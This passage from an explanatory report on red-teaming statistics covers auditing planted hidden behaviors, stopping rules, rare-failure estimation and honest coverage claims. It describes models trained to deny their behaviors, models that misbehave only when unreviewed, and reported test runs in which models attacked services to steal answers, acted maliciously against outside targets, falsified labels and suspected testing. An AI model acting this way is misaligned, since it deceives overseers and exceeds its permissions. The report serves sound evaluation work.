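| Tools | Planted models | Success rate | Natural types implied by 24 found |
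|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | Trained on documents, weaker training against admissions | 86.6% | 28 |
| Average across tools | Trained on documents, weaker training against admissions | 51.3% | 47 |
| Chat only | All 56 | 35.5% | 68 |
| Average across tools | Trained on conversations, stronger training against admissions | 22.2% | 108 |

Averaged across tools, changing only the training method moves the estimate from 47 to 108. A manager could therefore get a reassuring number by choosing planted failures that are easier to find, and she couldn't tell from the log which kind of plant the natural failures resembled.

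Planted behaviors are probably easier to find than failures that arise from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a behavior that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their agent also knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors. Models that acquired them after the researchers trained the add-on reported them in 22% and 26% of answers, while models that already had them did so in only 8% and 10%. A failure that has been in a model all along is closer to the second case.

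Other features make planted behaviors harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues report that AuditBench models trained on documents admitted their behavior in about 51% of test prompts before they were trained not to, and in about 2% after the stronger version of that training. By contrast, nobody has trained the customer-service agent to deny that it invents refunds, and a tester can catch it by checking the payment records.

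Some planted behaviors barely show up in the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed the planted behavior clearly enough for their study. An engineer has to make the same check. If one of the three plants that the teams missed had never worked, the teams would have found seven of nine working plants, and the estimate would fall from 34 natural types to 31.

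Results on less artificial failures are mixed. Anthropic used realistic variants of its own training process to produce four subtly misaligned models, and its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models. A brief human review also found highly concerning deception in each. But Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits gave no warning of the severe recklessness that later appeared in the cybersecurity incidents. These cases are too few to give a detection rate for natural failures, and the successful test used models that researchers had deliberately made worse.

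Kane and colleagues studied natural behaviors that other researchers had discovered, such as an open model's tendency to claim it had run code when it couldn't. They trained a small part of the model on obvious examples of a behavior and measured how quickly the model adopted it. Training 5% of the trainable add-on raised the false claims to 64% of the level reached by training all of it. Two behaviors that an extensive search had never found in this model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

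Kane and colleagues' method can reveal a behavior even when the situation that triggers it is absent. In a separate test, they built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from normal ones, but the partial training could. The auditor still has to know which behavior to test for, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

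### What a detection rate can establish

A planted test measures how often a team finds a known kind of failure with a given amount of effort. If two teams each spend a week on the customer-service agent and find nine of ten planted address leaks, the manager knows roughly how well a week's search finds that kind of leak, but she has learned little about how well it finds false refund claims.

Calculating a separate rate for each kind of plant helps. Suppose five of the ten planted types appear in response to ordinary requests and five need an unusual combination of events, and the teams find all five of the first kind but only two of the second. If the log's 24 natural types divide evenly between the two kinds, the estimate is 12 + 12 × 5/2 = 42 types, compared with 34 from the combined rate. The extra eight all need unusual conditions, so the manager also knows where to send the teams next.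 But each rate rests on only five plants, so the numbers are rough.

Planted failures are more reliable for comparing methods, because every method is tested on the same models. AuditBench gives strong evidence that its agent did better with a helper model writing varied prompts than with chat alone. But the ranking can depend on which failures are planted. On the hardest models to audit, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team choosing between methods should therefore look for one that does best on several kinds of planted failure. Thousands of runs let AuditBench measure success precisely on its own 56 models, but those models cover only 14 behaviors, a small sample of the ways a model can fail.

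Researchers can only plant failures that someone has imagined, because they have to describe the behavior in a system prompt, demonstrate it in conversations or at least design training that rewards it. Asking outsiders to choose the plants helps, since they may think of failures that the red team wouldn't, but they are also limited to what they can imagine. Replying to Marks (2025), *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Richard Ngo objected that great science develops new concepts that "can't be quantitatively compared" with the old ones. An auditor's score on 14 known behaviors could rise to 100% without anyone gaining the concept needed to recognize a fifteenth.

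An engineer could plant the customer-service agent's double refund only after thinking of two copies of the agent sharing a queue, and by then she could ask a team to test for it. Failures discovered after release can partly fill this gap. A manager could give an old version of the agent to testers who haven't heard what later went wrong with it and see whether they find the problem. This test includes failures nobody imagined when the original search ended, but only those someone eventually noticed.

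## When should a red team stop?

A manager who has an estimate of the missing failure types still has to decide whether finding them is worth another week of testing. That depends on what the week costs and how much harm a missed failure could do.

### How teams stop now

Two recent interview studies describe constraints on red teamers' work, although neither set out to study when to stop. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release. A finding at that stage can delay the product, and some managers resisted. One tester of a weather-prediction system said leaders ordered his team to stop its attacks after it broke into backend systems and the defenders could not fix the flaw. Another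 said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the testers should let the defending team win.

Others worked from lists. One expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A list like this gives testers a clear end point, but only for the terms on it.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts and wanted to cover as much of it as they could with varied prompts. One said that the fees for using models make efficiency important. Another said that "you can never say this is representative" because new attacks keep appearing. The researchers stopped recruiting participants when they judged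 that they had reached data saturation, but they were applying that rule to their interviews rather than to red teaming.

Both samples are small, and 15 of the 22 people in the second study were PhD students. The interviews show that deadlines, managers and costs can limit a search, but not how often each ends a search.

### Fifty sessions with nothing new

The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of sessions in a row without a new failure type. Suppose the teams testing the customer-service agent run 50 independent sessions and find nothing new. If each session had a chance *p* of revealing a new type, the chance of 50 sessions without one would be

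(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is 5.8% and is smaller for any larger *p*, so the teams can be 95% confident that the chance per session is no more than 5.8%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 6%, by dividing three by the number of sessions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

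A chance of 5.8% per session would mean a new type about every 17 sessions, so 50 sessions without a new type rule out only a high rate of discovery. At the rate estimated from the log, one new type in about 270 sessions, 50 sessions would reveal nothing new 83% of the time, even if about ten types were still undiscovered. The teams would need about 800 sessions without a new type to show that new types were that rare.

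The sessions also have to be independent, and variations on one idea are not. To account for groups of related sessions, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 50 sessions carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 11%. Kaur notes that the correction is only approximate. If an expert chooses every probe in response to the last one, Kaur counts the campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred probes. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first expert learned.

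### Waiting for a lucky run

The 5.8% bound holds if the teams decide in advance which 50 sessions will count, but not if they keep searching until 50 sessions in a row are clean. Suppose the agent has so many rare failure types that the chance of finding a new one in each session stays at 5.8% however long the search lasts. Any particular run of 50 sessions then has a 5% chance of being clean, but the teams have a 43% chance of seeing a clean run somewhere in their first 200 sessions and an 80% chance in their first 500. A manager who hears only about the last 50 sessions therefore can't tell whether the search is nearly finished or the teams got lucky.

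One fix is to finish exploring, run one final batch of 50 randomly chosen sessions and report the result whatever it is. If the batch reveals a new type and the teams want to try again, later batches must be larger. For example, the teams could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first batch and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To keep the bound at 5.8%, the first three batches would then need 62, 74 and 85 sessions with no new type.

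Sequential methods let a team check its results after every session. With an ordinary significance test, someone who keeps checking will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating an audit as a series of bets. Their method tests whether a model performs badly on some group of inputs, but the same idea works for new failure types.

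The teams start with an imaginary dollar and bet that new types are rare. After a session with nothing new, they multiply their money by 0.98/0.942, a gain of about 4%. After a session that reveals a new type, they multiply it by 0.02/0.058, a loss of about two thirds. If the chance of a new type were 5.8%, they would break even on average, and if it were higher, they would lose. A gambler with no advantage has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however he decides when to stop. So if the teams reach $20, they can stop and state with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type is below 5.8%. This takes 76 sessions if they find nothing new, and about 28 more for each new type they find on the way. They would need fewer sessions if they fixed the number in advance, but then they couldn't stop at any time.

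The bets still require sessions drawn at random from a fixed search. Zhou and colleagues' own tests let an auditor choose each case based on earlier results, but they have a different purpose, which is to check whether this auditor can find a group of inputs on which the model does badly.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they screen thousands of abstracts for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. Software can show the most promising abstracts first, so reviewers eventually meet long runs of irrelevant ones and are tempted to stop. Because the pile is finite, they can check a random sample of the unread abstracts first. If 3,000 abstracts remain and none of 300 chosen at random is relevant, the reviewers can be 95% confident that stopping would miss no more than 28 relevant ones. A red team can do the same with the unused scenarios on its list.

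### A ceiling on what is missing

A team could instead stop when its estimate of the missing mass falls below a ceiling such as 5%. The estimate from the log is 7.5%, so the team would continue. This rule uses more of the data than a clean run does, because it depends on how often each type has occurred. But it requires findings to be drawn at random and sorted correctly, and if the team checks the estimate repeatedly, it can fall below the ceiling by chance.

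Even a correct estimate can mislead, because a missing mass of 5% could be a single type that accounts for one failure in 20. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, therefore set an upper limit on how common any unseen type could be. A red team using this method chooses a frequency it cares about and stops when it is confident that every type at least that common has appeared.

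The basic version is easy to derive. If a type makes up a share *t* of failures, the chance of missing it in *n* random findings is at most e^(−*nt*). With *M* possible types, the chance of missing any type that common is at most *M* times as large. Setting this equal to the permitted error α gives

*t* = ln(*M*/α) / *n*

If the customer-service agent has at most 100 failure types, the log's 120 findings give 95% confidence that no unseen type makes up more than 6.3% of failures. Lowering that ceiling to 1% would take 760 findings, or 990 if the agent could have 1,000 types, so a poor guess about the number of types has a limited effect on how many findings the team needs. The team can also calculate this number before it starts, so it isn't tempted to wait for a lucky run.

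Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful ceiling can be calculated in advance if the number of types is unlimited, so they derive one from the observed counts. They tested their rules on data with many false rare categories, like the false singletons that a judge model's mistakes add to a log. Their rules remained stable, while rules based on estimated coverage sometimes stopped too early or required much more sampling.

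These ceilings are conservative because they have to hold for any set of frequencies. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gets lower ones by assuming a general pattern for how quickly frequencies fall from common types to rare ones. The paper applies the method to a police investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, a Mafia-type organization, around Milan. Investigators had identified members of several local branches, and the question was whether they had missed a large one. A large branch would justify more police work, but a few tiny ones might not. A red team has less reason to ignore rare failure types, because they can be the most harmful.

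### Several conditions at once

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing self-driving software in simulators that generate traffic scenes. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage of the required driving conditions and revealed few or no new kinds of valid failure, and when the interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow. Simulator errors must also have spoiled few runs, and every required driving condition must have been tested.

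The rule counts only what happened in a run, not what the testers asked for. In the main experiment, the simulator fully produced the requested conditions in 304 of 360 attempts and only partly in the other 56. Red teams also need to check that the requested conditions occurred, because a scenario about a customer who is owed two refunds tests nothing unusual if the conversation ends before the second refund comes up.

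This rule is harder to satisfy by accident than a clean run, and the list of required conditions forces a team to test areas it would otherwise neglect. However, users choose the limits, as they do with the saturation rules for interviews. A repetitive search will also meet the criteria for new coverage and new failures once it has tried everything on the list.

A team can know the failure rate precisely and still know little about how the agent fails, because a rare new failure type hardly changes the overall rate. If one session in 20 fails, 2,400 sessions give a 95% interval about 1.7 percentage points wide, regardless of how many failure types the team has missed.

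### Weighing harm against cost

The rules so far treat all new failure types as equally important. A manager who can put a price on harm could instead continue as long as

chance that a session reveals a new type × harm avoided by finding it > cost of a session

Software engineers have used a similar idea since at least 1993, when Chao and colleagues published a rule for debugging. Colombi and colleagues describe the rule as balancing the expected number of remaining bugs against the cost of testing.

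The customer-service teams can expect a new type about every 270 sessions. If a session costs $5, including the time to read the transcript, a new type costs about $1,350 to find. If an undiscovered type would do $400 of damage before someone noticed and fixed it, the teams should stop. But suppose that one unseen type in 100 would do $500,000 of damage and the rest $400. The average damage would then be about $5,400, and the teams should continue. The manager can't tell from the log which case is closer to the truth, and has to judge from what the agent can do, such as whether it can issue a $500,000 refund.

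To apply the rule, a team also has to record how much time it spends and how severe the failures are. Wei and colleagues evaluate their automated attacker partly by the number of distinct, confirmed failures it finds per unit of time, and report how severe those failures are. A team that tracked both could notice when it was still finding new failure types at a steady rate but none of them mattered much.

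Kaur decides how much evidence a clean test must provide by comparing the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and that the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. The test must then raise the odds that the model is acceptable from 1:1 to 100:1. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

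A type of failure can be so harmful that no practical amount of testing would show it is rare enough. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of $10,000 per million sessions from each type of failure. If each false refund claim costs $10, the company can accept one in 1,000 sessions, and about 3,000 sessions without one would be enough to show that the rate is no higher. If each leaked address costs $50,000, it can accept only one leak in five million sessions, and showing that the rate is no higher would take about 15 million sessions without a leak. The company would do better to remove the agent's access to addresses, or have separate software check every message that contains one, than to test for longer.

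### Failures too rare to find by testing

Failures that are rare in any one session happen regularly once an agent has many users. The table uses 2,300 test sessions, the size of Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, and assumes that test sessions resemble real use.

| The failure occurs in one session out of | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 test sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Expected occurrences in ten million sessions |
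|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 21% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.3% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23% | 3 million | 10 |

A failure that occurs in one session out of 100,000 would probably escape the audit and then happen about 100 times in ten million sessions of use. If a failure never appears in 2,300 sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.13%, or about 13,000 occurrences in ten million sessions. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds that a model has the lower of two failure rates, if one rate is half the other and the higher is below about one in 70,000.

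Researchers have several ways to study such failures without running millions of sessions. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will look safe in an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt, track how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

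In that trend, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 prompts once in 1,000. The logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, so the factor is three quarters. Multiplying by three quarters again gives −2.25, or about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 prompts. Another step gives about one in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

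When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method relies on the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual prompts can change the result. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the prompts simulating real use from the same source, and they extended the trend at most a thousandfold. Going from 2,300 sessions to ten million would extend it more than 4,000 times, and customers may behave quite differently from the testers.

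Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much repeated sampling can reveal. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small open models, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers with 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers with 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
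| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate barely changed, but the number of prompts that could produce a failure doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. A team that watched only the failure rate would have had no reason to continue after five tries.

Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model to predict which clean prompts would fail later. The 10% of clean prompts it ranked highest included 25% of those that later failed for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Choosing the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen. A red team with limited compute could start with the prompts these methods pick. But some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge model, which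 agreed with a human on 80% of 200 sampled answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about 14% of completely safe prompts will appear to fail at least once in 150 tries, so someone has to read the newly flagged answers.

Attackers can also repeat an attempt until it works. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a test with a small number of attempts, *n*, to predict how many harmful requests will succeed within a larger number, *N*. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve. The share of requests that still fail is then multiplied by about (*n*/*N*)^α, where α depends on how many requests have a very small chance of success. If 60% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will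 still fail after 1,000. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were typically off by no more than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack that does worse on the first attempt can do better after many, so a test with one attempt per request may rank attacks in the wrong order.

For a single known failure, a team can estimate the rate by making the failure more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. With their budget of about 65,000 model runs per estimate, ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. They got better estimates from importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered distribution and then correcting for the change. Suppose an altered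 version of the customer-service agent leaks an address in one session out of ten, and each of those sessions is 10,000 times as likely with the altered agent as with the original. The original agent's rate is then 1/10 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000, and the team can estimate it from a few hundred sessions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers to a single prompt, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) covers rare events in models that can work as agents. The altered model used for sampling must be able to produce every failure that the original can. If the original sometimes leaks addresses in Spanish but the altered model never does, the estimate will omit those leaks and be too low.

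All these methods need a definition of the failure before they start. They can show that a known type is more common than it looked, or likely to appear once millions of people use the agent, but they can't discover a new type.

### When to switch and when to measure

When a search stops turning up new failure types, the manager can stop, try another method, or spend the remaining money on measuring the known failures. It usually makes sense to try another method before stopping, since a few dozen sessions may be enough to show that the first search missed something.

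One red-teaming method can be better than another even if it succeeds less often. Kaur compares two imaginary red teams. The first breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. The second team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team provide less evidence that a model is acceptable than one by the first. A manager can estimate both success rates by testing a team on some models with planted failures and some that are known to be sound.

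Cost matters too. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to generate attacks with a cheap model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, a modest improvement over the 54% they would have gotten by always picking the model that won more often. When one choice was more than 100 times better than the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they are most useful when a wrong choice would matter most.

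The manager can stop searching when several different methods no longer find new failure types that justify the cost of finding them. Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical version of this condition. They prove that passing an audit guarantees a model has no failures above a chosen size only if the auditor would eventually find any such failure that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. If the auditor is weak, a pass shows only that this auditor found nothing.

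Measuring known failures can become more valuable than searching for new types long before the search stops finding them. Suppose the customer-service agent gave out a stranger's address once in 2,400 test sessions. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 95,000 to one in 430, so ten million sessions could produce between about 100 and 23,000 leaks. Narrowing that range would probably help the manager more than finding a 25th failure type. To narrow it, the team would write many realistic variations of the request that caused the leak and count how often each one causes another.

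Measuring a known type also has a clearer end than searching for unknown ones. *CELEUS* (2026) describes evaluations that stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, using intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), testing stops when the whole interval lies on one side of an acceptable limit. After *n* samples, that interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

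√[ln(2 log₂(2*n*) / δ) / (2*n*)]

where δ is the permitted chance of error. This formula works for any rate, which makes it wasteful for rare failures. With no failures in 50 samples and δ at 5%, the upper limit is 24%, compared with 5.8% for a batch chosen in advance. It would take about 900 clean samples to bring the limit down to 5.8%. For a serious and rare failure, a team should use a method designed for rates close to zero, such as the bets described earlier.

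### Testing after release

Real users produce millions of sessions with the agent, more than a red team can run. If a failure occurs 100 times in ten million sessions and the company checks a random 1% of the sessions, its sample has a 63% chance of including at least one occurrence. Checking 3% raises the chance to 95%.

Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in use. A developer would track the highest probability of a harmful answer among recent prompts and estimate how much longer the model could run before the risk became too high. Forecasts based on real prompts would depend less on testers' guesses about what people will ask, and the developer could correct the forecasts as new data arrived. In their study, though, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only on model-generated prompts.

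Monitoring lets a company stop its search earlier when failures do little harm and can be undone. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the company can find the mistake in its payment records and send the money. It can't take back a leaked address, so it has to test for leaks and put safeguards in place before release. In both cases the manager should keep some of the budget for later, because a new tool, a new group of customers or a complaint that fits no existing type is a good reason to start searching again.

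## What can a report honestly claim about coverage?

After a search ends, the team has to explain its coverage to people who took no part in it, such as the executives who approve a release, a regulator or customers. A report can make any of four claims about coverage, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the invented log supports |
|---|---|---|
| These failures exist | At least one finding of each type that other people can check | The claim holds for all 24 types, provided someone has checked the findings |
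| The team tested these listed risks | The list, the number of sessions on each item, and proof that the intended situation occurred | Nothing, because the log leaves out sessions without a failure |
| The search was turning up little that was new | The findings in order, one frozen codebook, counts of rare types, and some randomly chosen sessions | Partial support: one new type in the last 20 findings, but nine types found only once |
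| Few failures remain | A limit on the number of very rare types and on what lies outside the search frame | Nothing |

Open-ended searches are best at showing that failures exist, since one confirmed finding is enough, however coders later sort it.

A coverage grid can mark a listed risk, such as address leaks, as "tested" after one session or after 1,000. If the sessions revealed no leak, the report should give the number of sessions so that readers can work out how common leaks could still be.

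The claim that a search was finding few new failure types describes that search more than the agent, because a different kind of search may still find new types on its first day.

Teams can rarely support the claim that few failures remain. As the invented agents with 34 and 441 types showed, a log like this one can't rule out hundreds of very rare types, or failures outside the search frame such as the double refund. The claim is also ambiguous, because "few" could mean few types or few occurrences.

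An agent's design sometimes justifies a narrow version of the claim. If the agent can only send messages from an approved list of 200, the team can read them all.

Writers rarely say outright that few failures remain, but their wording can imply it. For example, "Extensive testing found no further issues" describes the testing, and many readers will take it as a claim about the agent.

### How two developers word their limits

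In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that "full coverage is impossible" and lists seven blind spots in its automated behavioral audit:

- simulated scenarios that may not unfold as real ones would
- flaws in the test computers that may tip off the model
- limited coverage of very long tasks
- other AI agents that the investigator model only imitates
- languages other than English
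- subtle misbehavior after a user has jailbroken the model
- limited coverage of impossible tasks

Outsiders can use this list to decide what to test next, but it gives no amounts. For example, most sessions were in English, but the entry on languages doesn't include the number in other languages. The audit's scores have 95% confidence intervals, but these account only for chance variation among sessions like the ones Anthropic ran, so the shortage of long tasks in the audit doesn't make them wider.

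Anthropic also gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal messages and asked it to check a near-final draft of the alignment section. The model wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots left out some gaps staff knew about, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that the internal discussion was mainly about behaviors too rare to characterize with any feasible number of sessions. It considers this an inherent limit of behavioral testing rather than a temporary blind spot.

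The reply is reasonable for the rarest behaviors, but Anthropic could still say roughly how common an unseen behavior could be. If a behavior never appeared in 4,100 independent sessions, it could still occur in as many as one session in 1,400, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is looser for a behavior that only a few of the scenarios could bring out.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and expanded its account of the limits six days later. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and placed two services nearby that the model could attack to steal the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result provides "limited evidence about other tasks".

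Another result in the same card shows why the caution is needed. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking challenges in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often suspected a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. But a reader who saw only the test with the planted services could have concluded that Astra doesn't attack systems outside its task.

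The outside testers also acknowledged the limits of their work. The institute described its tests as covering "a small band of undesired behaviors". Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned, because its time was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned being tested.

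OpenAI discloses one gap in coverage that it knows matters. During internal testing, staff saw agents working for the same user communicate with one another, but none of the measurements in the card cover this behavior. OpenAI can therefore say that it happens, but not how common it is.

Both companies mostly avoid claiming that few failures remain. Their most confident claims are comparisons between models. OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its tests support this for the situations they cover. In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned "by essentially all available measures". Those measures miss the same kinds of failure in every model, so a model can be the best on all of them and still have many undiscovered failures. In the same passage, Anthropic warned that its methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced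 systems.

### When the testers come from one model family

One objection to Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is that other Claude models did most of the evaluating. Models trained by one company on similar data may share assumptions about which situations are worth trying and which excuses are reasonable. If the investigator, the judge and the target all accept the same excuse, the judge's approval adds little evidence.

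This weakens the verdict, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In the security benchmark, the two Claude models missed many of the same known vulnerabilities, which gives some support to the worry.

The practice continued in September. Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards investigated Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts and reviewed the write-up. OpenAI also used its own models to look for signs that Astra was gaming its tests and to judge whether its simulations were realistic.

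Anthropic checks whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first model to show this bias since Opus 4.7. The check can detect favoritism, but a judge that overlooked the same failure in every company's models would pass it. A report should therefore name the models that investigated and judged, and include how people or another company's model judged a sample of the transcripts.

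### What belongs in the report

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for disclosing their details. The organizers of only three exercises had published examples of the harmful behavior they found, and only one exercise's organizers had released all 38,961 of its attacks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had promoted red teaming without settling how to document or report the findings. The paper proposes a bank of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise.

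Many of these questions would improve a coverage statement today. They cover the blind spots that the choice of team members may create, the team's instructions and tools, the time and money it used, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. But the question bank doesn't cover how the team sorted its findings, how many failure types it found only once, or why it stopped.

Qualitative researchers have checklists that fill some of these gaps. COREQ, a 32-item list from 2007 for studies based on interviews and focus groups, covers who conducted the interviews, how many people coded the data and whether the researchers discussed saturation. The *Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research*, from 2014, includes the criteria researchers used to decide they needed no more data. Neither has an item for estimating what the study missed, so a red team has to add one.

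| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Search frame | The version of the model, its tools and permissions, the languages, the length of sessions and the instructions to testers |
| Effort | Sessions, hours and cost, including sessions in which nothing went wrong |
| Who searched | The testers' expertise, their ties to the developer, and the models that investigated and judged |
| Codebook | The definitions, each change to them, and whether coders re-sorted earlier findings afterward |
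| Reliability | Agreement between coders for each common type, and every disputed finding in the rare ones |
| Discovery curve | New types at each stage, with the effort each stage took |
| Rare types | The number found once and the number found twice |
| Estimates | The chance that the next finding is new and the number of unseen types, with intervals and assumptions |
| Reason for stopping | The rule, when the team chose it, and whether money or a deadline ended the search first |
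| Areas not tested | Known gaps, and any cases where the intended situation failed to occur |

Changes to the codebook are easy to overlook. For Astra, OpenAI increased the number of categories of misaligned behavior it tracks from six to 11. This doesn't affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the same monitor labeled both models' behavior on the same 54,218 tasks. But anyone who compared the number of categories flagged in this card with the number in an earlier one could conclude that the model had become worse, when the number had risen only because the list was longer.

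A team also has to keep the records behind its claims. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 tests from a large public collection and tried to reconstruct claims made from past results. For 110 of the tests, the evidence needed to do this was not stored with the test. Often nothing linked the original results to the claim, and sometimes the judge's decisions were missing. The count covers only one version of one collection, so it doesn't describe AI testing in general.

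Rerunning a test doesn't fill a gap in the records, because it produces new evidence instead of recovering the old. This matters even more in an open-ended search, where testers improvise. If a team saves only its final list of 24 types, nobody can later redraw the discovery curve or check which types were found only once.

Saved records also let others see which conclusions depend on the counting method. Qin and Tong compared two documented ways of scoring the same attacks on AI agents. Gemini 2.0 resisted the attacks better than GPT-4o-mini under one method and worse under the other, while Claude 3.5 came first under both.

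### Two statements about one log

Suppose the two teams held about 2,400 chat sessions with the customer-service agent before their money ran out. An overclaiming report might read:

> Two independent red teams tested the agent comprehensively and reached saturation. Their work covered 92.5% of its failures, and those that remain are rare and minor.

A more honest one would be longer:

> Two teams held about 2,400 chat sessions with one copy of the agent, nearly all in English. They worked separately but from the same instructions, and logged 120 failures, which coders sorted into 24 types using one codebook. An outside reviewer checked at least one finding of each type against the company's records. The last 20 findings included one new type. Nine types appeared once and four appeared twice. If the findings were random draws, the chance that the next one is a new type would be about 7.5%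 (95% interval 1% to 14%). The search could reach an estimated 34 types (26 to 69), or many more if most are very rare. The teams followed up some of their successes, so these estimates may be too low. A second coder would merge two of the types found once, which would lower the estimate of 34 to 28. The teams stopped because the budget ran out. They did not test several copies of the agent working at once, and they held very few sessions in other languages. The log gives no basis for estimating how many failures lie in those areas or how harmful any unseen failure could be.

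The table explains the differences.

| Overclaiming version | Problem |
|---|---|
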